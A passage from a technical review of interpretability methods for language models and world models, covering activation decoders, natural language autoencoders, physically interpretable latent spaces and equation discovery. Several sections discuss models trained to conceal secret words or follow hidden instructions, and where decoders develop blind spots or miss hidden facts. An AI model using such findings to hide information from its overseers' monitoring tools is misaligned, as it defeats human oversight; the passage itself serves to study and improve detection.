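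Later that year, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models that make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appears in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. So a model can represent a fact that its output contradicts. But these models had also learned to answer correctly when Bob was absent, which may have made the right answer unusually easy to find.

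### Decoders that answer in words

More recent decoders are themselves language models. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders on about a million examples. The decoders had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, give yes-or-no classifications of the text, and produce the words before or after the point where the researchers had recorded the activations. The decoder receives an activation vector at a placeholder in its prompt, followed by the question.

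The researchers then tested the decoders on models that concealed information. Twenty of them gave hints about a secret word but never stated it in their output. The decoder found the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal states. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it succeeded in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. But methods that only prompt the model and read its output did better on one of the three kinds of secret.

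These results are encouraging because the decoder was trained on questions about facts available in the text and tested on questions about facts missing from it. The reporter for the vault has to generalize in a similar way. But a secret word is an ordinary human concept, so the test doesn't involve mismatched concepts. Even so, the decoder missed the word in about four out of five cases.

A decoder of this kind can also produce good answers without reading much from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, a language model given the original text and no activations does just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists detecting such shortcuts as an open technical challenge. The secret-word test is less vulnerable to such shortcuts because the word isn't in the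 prompt.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that decoders trained further on activations from secret-keeping models can develop blind spots for particular concepts. More training on the target therefore doesn't always improve a decoder, and a decoder's failure to report information is not good evidence that the information is absent.

### A round trip through text

Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks trained together at Anthropic. The first turns an activation vector $h$ into a short text, and the second turns the text back into a vector $\hat h$. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$, a round-trip residual with text in place of an image.

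The reconstructed vectors explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals (an R² of 0.6 to 0.8), so the typical error was still 45% to 63% of the originals' standard deviation.

Some of the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, converted both versions of the description back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. With a strong enough edit, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

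But the descriptions contain many false claims. They tend to get the general theme right but the specifics wrong, such as by naming a king whom the text never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of verifiably false claims doesn't fall with training.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 project, tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions at all. Before the main training, the two networks normally practise on summaries written by a version of Claude. The researchers replaced these with deliberately false statements. After training on activations from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

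| Starting descriptions | Variance explained | Claims rated true |
|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Reconstruction was almost equally good, although nearly all the claims in the second row were false. In the first row, 21% of the claims were true before the main training, so training for reconstruction made the descriptions less accurate. One reason may be that most descriptions, even false ones, quote the last word of the text correctly. A version that practised only on the final paragraph of each summary, which covers that last word, reached 0.67. The second network can also learn to use patterns that mean nothing to a human reader, like the dots that CycleGAN hid in its maps. The researchers used a small model and little data. The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 were more accurate, with 64% of claims about the theme rated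 true but only 24% of claims about details.

In the vault example, an omission would be as serious as a false claim. The description "A diamond stands on a pedestal in a bright room" might be enough to reconstruct most of the latent state. If the tampering accounts for 1% of the variance, omitting it lowers the score by at most 0.01, which is half the difference between the two rows of the table.

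In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found signs of this trade-off. They tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations contain facts that the model doesn't state reliably when asked: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's writer. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. But with longer training, accuracy on the historical period fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that facts that help more with reconstruction may replace facts useful to an investigator.

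Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with the descriptions, so a good enough reader could find these facts in the "observation", which is not true of the theft. The network that writes the descriptions is a retrained copy of Qwen3-8B, so it may be doing some of the reasoning itself, as a powerful probe can.

Another of their tests is closer to the vault, because it concerns the model and not the text. Qwen3-8B received 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When its last answer was wrong, the description had to show whether the mark had caused the error. The researchers knew whether it had, because they had also asked the question without the misleading mark. Neither longer training nor any of their changes to the method clearly improved the results. The activations may contain little information about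 what the model would have answered without the mark.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase in which another language model, acting as a judge, rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. This helps only with claims that the judge can verify from the text. Like the people who label the vault's frames, the judge can't tell whether a statement about a hidden fact is correct, so it can't reward the correct ones.

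A small version of the vault could test the two reporters in a physical world model. In the simulated cart-pole, the camera could sometimes freeze and send the same frame for ten steps while the cart keeps moving. To predict the first frame after a freeze, the world model has to track the real cart. A probe trained only on normal frames could learn either the cart's real position or its position in the picture, since the two are the same there. Testing the probe during a freeze would show which it had learned. The simulator would supply the cart's true position for comparison, whereas nobody has the true position of the diamond.

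## Can a latent space be built to be readable from the start?

Decoders and probes are applied after training has set the latent coordinates. Designers can instead constrain training so that an expert can read the latent state directly, for example with the cart's position as the first number and its velocity as the second. Recorded observations alone can't determine these coordinates, because infinitely many latent spaces fit them equally well. Researchers have tried adding labels combined with textbook equations, a preference for short equations, and assumptions about randomness in the environment.

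### Tying coordinates to named quantities

Peper and colleagues propose four design principles for physically interpretable world models. They tested each on the cart-pole and on Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land. Their baseline had 64 latent coordinates, and they trained the first few to match physical quantities.

| Principle | Example | Effect in the tests |
|---|---|---|
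| Give each part of the latent state its own function | Some coordinates describe motion, others appearance | Smaller errors in long predictions |
| Build in known transformations | Moving the cart in the image must move the position coordinate by a matching amount | Smaller errors in Lunar Lander, less effect on the cart-pole |
| Use every kind of label available | Positions come from labels, and velocities from changes in position | Smaller errors at all horizons |
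| Draw different objects with different decoders | One network draws the cart and another the pole | Smaller networks but worse images |

The last principle is meant to make decoders small enough for mathematical verification. Splitting the decoder into three cut its parameters by 28% on the cart-pole and 78% in Lunar Lander. The mean squared error rose by 81% and 63%, though Peper and colleagues call the image quality comparable. The small decoders received the exact physical state while the single decoder received latent states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

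The Physically Interpretable World Model, or PIWM, goes further by putting textbook equations in place of the learned dynamics. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, describe several versions. The most accurate one trains in three stages:

1. An encoder and decoder learn to compress camera frames and redraw them. The encoder is then frozen.
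2. A second encoder learns to turn the compressed frame into physical quantities, using labels.
3. The equations of motion receive these quantities and predict the next ones. Training adjusts only the unknown constants $\theta$ in the equations, such as the pole's mass.

The prediction has the form

$$\hat z_{t+2} = \phi(z_t, z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}; \theta)$$

where people choose the form of $\phi$ in advance. It needs two consecutive states because a single frame doesn't show velocity. The second encoder is close to an ordinary probe, but here the rollout itself takes place in physical quantities, so an expert can read every step without decoding anything.

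Exact labels are often unavailable outside a simulator, so Mao and colleagues used intervals. If the rail is 5 metres long, for example, an interval width of 5% is 25 cm. For each frame, they shift the interval's centre by up to 12.5 cm from the cart's true position, draw 50 values from the interval and train the encoder towards their average.

They describe this as weaker supervision than ordinary noisy labels, but averaging the 50 values gives an ordinary noisy label, within about a centimetre or two of the shifted centre. If each frame gets its own random shift, as their description implies, the errors largely cancel over a dataset of 60,000 recordings. A real position sensor may be off in the same direction for minutes at a time, and those errors would not cancel.

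Mao and colleagues tested PIWM on the cart-pole, Lunar Lander and Donkey Car, a small self-driving racing car. Over 30 predicted steps, its errors were smaller than those of several earlier physics-based methods and of purely data-driven networks, whose errors grew quickly. The three-stage version did best when its image code was discrete, probably because the limited set of codes filtered out visual noise. A version that learned images and physical quantities with one encoder did better with continuous codes.

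For cart-pole and Lunar Lander, the fitted constants were close to the simulator's. For Donkey Car, nobody knew the true constants and the equations only approximated a car, so that test shows how stable the predictions were but not whether PIWM found the right physics.

### When the expert's equation is wrong

PIWM has an advantage partly because it is given the right equations. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that if the equations leave out something important, such as tyre slip, the constants may partly compensate, but accuracy will fall.

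This compensation can mislead an expert. Suppose someone models a pendulum with the small-swing equation $\ddot q = -kq$ instead of $\ddot q = -\sin q$, in the earlier units where gravity is 1, and trains it on swings of 90 degrees to each side. These take about 7.4 time units, so the fit gives

$$k \approx \left(\frac{2\pi}{7.4}\right)^2 \approx 0.72$$

The rollouts look good on similar swings. But an expert who reads $k$ as gravity would get about 7.1 m/s² instead of 9.8, and the model's small swings would be too slow.

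An energy check wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the wrong equation also conserves a quantity that looks like energy. A prediction that obeys a built-in law is not evidence that the law is right, as with the weather models with built-in humidity limits. Comparing the model with recordings of small swings would expose the error, as would fitting $k$ separately at different amplitudes.

The three-stage training freezes the encoder before fitting the constants, so fitting a wrong equation can't distort the positions. If the encoder and the equation are trained together, a bad equation can also lead to bad coordinates.

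### Searching for short equations

If nobody knows the equations, a program can search for them. SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, starts from a library of candidate terms such as $1$, $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_1^2$ and $z_1 z_2$. It writes the rate of change of the state as a weighted sum of them,

$$\dot z = \Xi\, \theta(z)$$

where $\theta(z)$ now stands for the list of terms and $\Xi$ for their coefficients. The search favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero.

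Short equations can favour natural coordinates. The spring from earlier obeys $\dot q = v$ and $\dot v = -q$, which takes two terms. In the scrambled coordinates $z_1 = 2q + v$ and $z_2 = q + v$, it takes four:

$$\dot z_1 = -3z_1 + 5z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = -2z_1 + 3z_2$$

A search for the shortest equation would therefore reject these scrambled coordinates. But it can't identify position and velocity, because this spring has the same two-term equation after any rotation of $(q, v)$. A coordinate that is half position and half velocity would have an equally short equation.

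SINDy needs the state variables as input, so it can't work directly on pixels. In 2019, Kathleen Champion and colleagues combined it with an autoencoder, which finds the coordinates while SINDy finds the equation. The training loss has four parts:

$$\lVert x - d(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert \dot x - J_d\, \Xi\theta(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert J_h\, \dot x - \Xi\theta(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda_3 \lVert \Xi \rVert_1$$

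Here $J_h$ and $J_d$ are the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder, which convert rates of change between pixels and latent coordinates. The first term is the reconstruction error. The next two compare the equation's rate of change with the recorded one, in pixels and then in latent coordinates. The last term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

If predictions were compared only in latent coordinates, a model could reduce its error without predicting better by shrinking all latent states, as in Huang's collapsed pendulum model. The pixel comparison prevents this because pixel error doesn't shrink with the latent states.

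One of the systems that Champion and colleagues recovered was a pendulum in simulated video. The method found an equation of the right form, in which the acceleration is proportional to the sine of the latent coordinate. The sine also fixes the coordinate's units. If the latent coordinate were twice the angle, its equation would be

$$\ddot z = -2\sin(z/2)$$

and a library that contains $\sin z$ but not $\sin(z/2)$ could not express this exactly. So the result is readable partly because the researchers included the right function in the library.

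In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues looked for state variables in videos without assuming any equation. Their program first estimates how many variables a video requires, then compresses the frames into that many variables. According to Peper and colleagues, the program's long-term predictions were more stable than those of standard autoencoders.

The number of variables is useful to an expert because it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. A double pendulum should need four variables: two angles and two angular velocities. If a program finds only two, it has missed something. But a correct count doesn't show what each coordinate represents, or whether the coordinates are mixtures of angles and velocities.

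Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, point out that equation discovery has succeeded mostly at rediscovering the known equations of isolated systems. Larger problems are harder because the search needs variables at the right level of detail, and finding those is often the main scientific difficulty.

### Noise as a ruler

Under suitable assumptions, contrastive learning can recover the state up to a simple transformation without labels or equations. González Laiz and colleagues' method trains a model to distinguish each true next observation from wrong ones. The model does this best when it scores a pair of states by how much more likely the second is to occur after the first than at a random moment.

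Suppose the true dynamics add Gaussian noise with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and the wrong observations come evenly from all states. The best score is then

$$\log \frac{p(s' \mid s)}{p(s')} = -\frac{\lVert s' - F(s) \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

If the model scores pairs by $-\lVert z' - f(z) \rVert^2$, the two scores agree for all pairs only if distances between latent states are proportional to distances between the corresponding true states. The latent space can therefore be a rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly scaled copy of the true state space, but not a bent one. If the noise is stronger in some directions than others, the copy can also be stretched unevenly.

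The noise provides a scale for distances in the latent space. Suppose random bumps move the cart by about a centimetre wherever it is on the rail. If a latent coordinate squeezed the left half of the rail, the bumps would look smaller there than on the right. A model that assumes equal-sized bumps everywhere would then fit the recordings less well.

The argument needs several conditions:

- The history of observations that the encoder receives must determine the state.
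- Noise must affect every direction in the state space, and its distribution must match the one the model assumes.
- The recordings must cover the states widely, and training must come close to the best possible solution.

Even then, the expert gets the state only up to an affine transformation, so the latent dynamics can look as unfamiliar as the scrambled spring matrix. But undoing an affine transformation takes few labels. If five latent coordinates are an affine transformation of the five cart-pole numbers, each physical quantity is a weighted sum of the five coordinates plus a constant. Without measurement errors, six well-chosen labelled frames would determine the weights and the constant. Identifiability therefore greatly reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it.

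*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz et al., 2026) tested the effect of noise on 71 simulated chaotic systems. An affine map recovered the true state with a median R² of about 0.8 without noise and 0.98 at the highest noise level. This fits the theory, but many systems that engineers model have little noise. Noise can also be missing in some directions. In a cart-pole simulator, for example, a random push changes the velocities directly but changes the positions only through the velocities. Schmidt and colleagues don't expect an affine map to recover the state in their control tasks, because those tasks have no noise.

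### world2vec on control tasks

world2vec comes from the group that published the critique of DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, and tries to fix the problems found there. The latent dynamics predict how fast the latent state changes instead of the next state itself:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = \hat z_t + \Delta t\, f(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

The encoder receives three frames, so it can infer velocities. Training compares whole rollouts of 10 to 40 steps with the encoded observations, instead of checking one step at a time. To stop the latent states from collapsing, one version uses LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty and the other uses a contrastive term that pushes the latent states of different observations apart.

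Schmidt and colleagues trained world2vec on 200,000 frames per task from randomly controlled episodes, without rewards. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that brings the predicted latent states close to the encoding of a goal image. The table shows latent rollout consistency (LRC) after one second, averaged over three tasks, and the reward for each task.

| Model | Parameters | LRC | Pendulum | Reacher | Cart-pole |
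|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 18 million | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, Gaussian | 0.3 million | 96.1% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 0.3 million | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The contrastive version's results on the pendulum and Reacher are impressive for a small model trained without rewards. With the Gaussian penalty, lengthening training rollouts from one step to 20 raised LRC from 59% to 90% on the pendulum and from 0% to 86% on the cart-pole.

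Some of the comparisons depend on the set-up. On Reacher, the contrastive version earned a reward of 895 at 8.3 frames per second, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 ran at 25. At 25 frames per second, the contrastive version's reward fell to 618, below theirs, although the Gaussian version improved to 759.

The table's LRC of zero for LeWorldModel on Reacher comes from a model trained on LeWorldModel's original data, which differ from the test episodes. When Schmidt and colleagues trained it on the same Reacher data as world2vec, its LRC rose to 95.2% but its reward fell to 21. In LeWorldModel's own Reacher test, with goals 25 steps ahead, it succeeded 82% of the time and the contrastive world2vec 86%. With goals 200 steps ahead, the rates were 53% and 80%.

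Schmidt and colleagues ran the competing models themselves with default settings, but chose world2vec's planner settings separately for each task. Results from another group would therefore be stronger evidence. That group would also need a way to supply the goal, which for Reacher meant calculating the arm position that reaches the target and rendering an image of the arm in that position.

The cart-pole is the most informative case because both versions fail at it despite a high LRC. In separate tests, the Gaussian version had an LRC of 89%, but a nonlinear probe recovered the physical state with an R² of only 0.39, so the high LRC doesn't make this model faithful. The contrastive version kept more information, with an R² of 0.80, but still could not swing the pole up.

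The problem seems to lie in learning from images. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the images with a scrambled form of the cart's position and the pole's angle, both versions solved the task. Their reward fell only from about 850 to 700 as the number of scrambling layers rose from one to five, whereas LeWorldModel's controller had failed at two layers in the group's earlier study. The comparison is not exact because the two experiments scramble different inputs.

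Predicting a rate of change also makes it possible to change the time step after training. A Reacher model trained at 10 frames per second also worked at 50 when the researchers made $\Delta t$ five times smaller. For the one start and target they show, the reward was 952 at 50 frames per second and 903 at 10.

### Equations for chaotic systems

The control version of world2vec uses an ordinary neural network for $f$, so its dynamics are still unreadable. For the 71 chaotic systems, which had no actions, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network with a SINDy library. They hid each system's state variables by using a fixed random network to turn them into 50 numbers, then trained the encoder and the equation together.

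The SINDy version predicted about as well as one with a neural network, so a short list of polynomial terms can be flexible enough to describe the latent dynamics, at least for these systems. But the test favoured SINDy, because the true equations were all polynomials and the researchers supplied the highest power in each one.

Good predictions don't show that all 71 equations were right term by term. Schmidt and colleagues print the recovered equation for one system, SprottA, which they chose because it was among the ten with the highest LRC and its equations agreed best across three training runs. To make the equation readable, they fitted an affine map from the latent states to the true ones, rewrote the equation in the true coordinates and dropped coefficients below 0.1. Fitting this map requires the true states, which nobody would have for an unknown system.

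Comparing equations across training runs is more widely useful because it doesn't require knowing the true system. Each run has its own coordinates, so the researchers first fit an affine map from one run's latent states to another's, then use it to convert the coefficients and compare them. If the equations still disagree, either at least one is wrong or the coordinates differ by more than an affine map. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the runs could share the same error.

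### Adding coordinates to a finished model

A designer may not want to retrain a large model to make it readable. In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) freeze a trained video generator and learn only a small map from the generator's internal state to new coordinates. The generator still produces the videos, and the new coordinates are for analysis.

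Their theorem relies on extra information, such as the time or the commands sent to a robot. Given the current state and this information, each coordinate's next value must vary independently of the others. The extra information must also change these variations in enough different ways. Under these and some technical conditions, each learned coordinate corresponds to one true coordinate:

$$z_i = \phi_i(s_{\pi(i)})$$

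where $\pi$ changes the order and each $\phi_i$ is an invertible rescaling. This separates the quantities from one another, which an affine guarantee doesn't, but it may bend the scale of each one. A random bump that moves the cart and the pole together would violate the independence assumption.

Sandilya and colleagues tested their method on simulated falling objects and robots, including a two-legged walking robot called Microduck. The two versions closest to the theorem kept almost all the information about the state, with an R² of at least 0.998 for a nonlinear probe. But the average correlation between the learned coordinates and their matched true coordinates was only 0.63 to 0.70.

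Such a correlation is weak evidence that the method separated the quantities. Mixing two independent quantities of equal spread by a 45-degree rotation, the worst possible angle, still gives a matched correlation of 0.71. A nonlinear change of scale could also lower the score, but cubing an evenly distributed quantity only reduces the correlation to 0.92, so mixed coordinates are a more likely explanation. iVAE, an older method, scored about the same on all three systems.

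The method also recovered which quantities influence which others at the next step. For falling objects, it found every link without error. However, the researchers had aligned the learned coordinates with the true states and had told the program how many causes each quantity has. The result is good evidence that the frozen generator kept the information about these links, but it doesn't show that someone could have found them without knowing the true states.

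On Microduck, the researchers tested the effect of actions by changing a walking command and comparing the predicted change in velocity over one second with the simulator's. For a command to walk backwards, the predicted change was in the right direction but too small. An expert could use such a model to predict the direction of the robot's response, but should be careful about using it to predict the size.

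### Mechanisms that can be reused

Posner and colleagues argue that readable coordinates are only part of what a scientist needs. Interpretability researchers study the model, but a model can predict well without containing the mechanisms that operate in the world. They therefore propose mechanistic world models, whose dynamics consist of separate, reusable parts instead of one large function.

They borrow an example from the philosophy of science to illustrate the difference. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from its height, or the height from the shadow. Both calculations predict correctly, but only the height explains the shadow. Training a model purely for prediction does not reward it for distinguishing between the two calculations.

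In their design, a mechanism is a rule and the types of quantity it accepts and returns. For example, the rule "position changes at the rate given by velocity" could apply both to the cart's position and velocity and to the pole's angle and angular velocity. The model would learn the rule once, and a separate structure would record which variables fill which roles in each system. Training would favour a small set of rules that many systems share.

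Changing one part of an environment can help identify these rules. If we add friction to the spring, only one number in its matrix changes, while in the scrambled coordinates all four do:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.5 \\ -0.2 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ -0.1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

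The criterion of explaining a change by altering as few mechanisms as possible would therefore favor position and velocity over the scrambled coordinates. It could also rule out the coordinates $v$ and $-q$. Without friction, these gave exactly the same matrix as position and velocity, so the preference for short equations couldn't tell the two pairs apart. With friction, $v$ loses 10% of its value at each step, so it no longer follows the shared rule for a position.

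Posner and colleagues conclude that this kind of organisation has to come from training and can't simply be extracted afterwards. Part of their evidence is the transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law, but given the results in *From Kepler to Newton*, that failure may be due more to one training set-up than to prediction in general. They leave open whether larger predictive models might develop such mechanisms without special design.

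The preference for few mechanisms is an assumption about the world. It works for the spring because friction affects only one equation. In a biological system, one change may affect many processes at once, and a model restricted to small changes could produce a simple but wrong explanation. Theories of causal representation learning have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their guarantees hold under specific conditions, and Posner and colleagues note that their successes come mainly from synthetic benchmarks.

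*Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning for scientific discovery, argues that many incompatible mechanisms usually fit the same observations, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that a model has found the right one. Its example is Gregor Mendel, who discovered discrete hereditary factors by choosing clear-cut traits, controlling which plants he crossed, repeating the crosses and testing a small set of hypotheses. A readable explanation of a world model likewise needs experiments that could prove it wrong. Someone who thinks a latent coordinate is the spring's velocity could add friction, predict which coefficient should change, and retrain the model on the new recordings to check.
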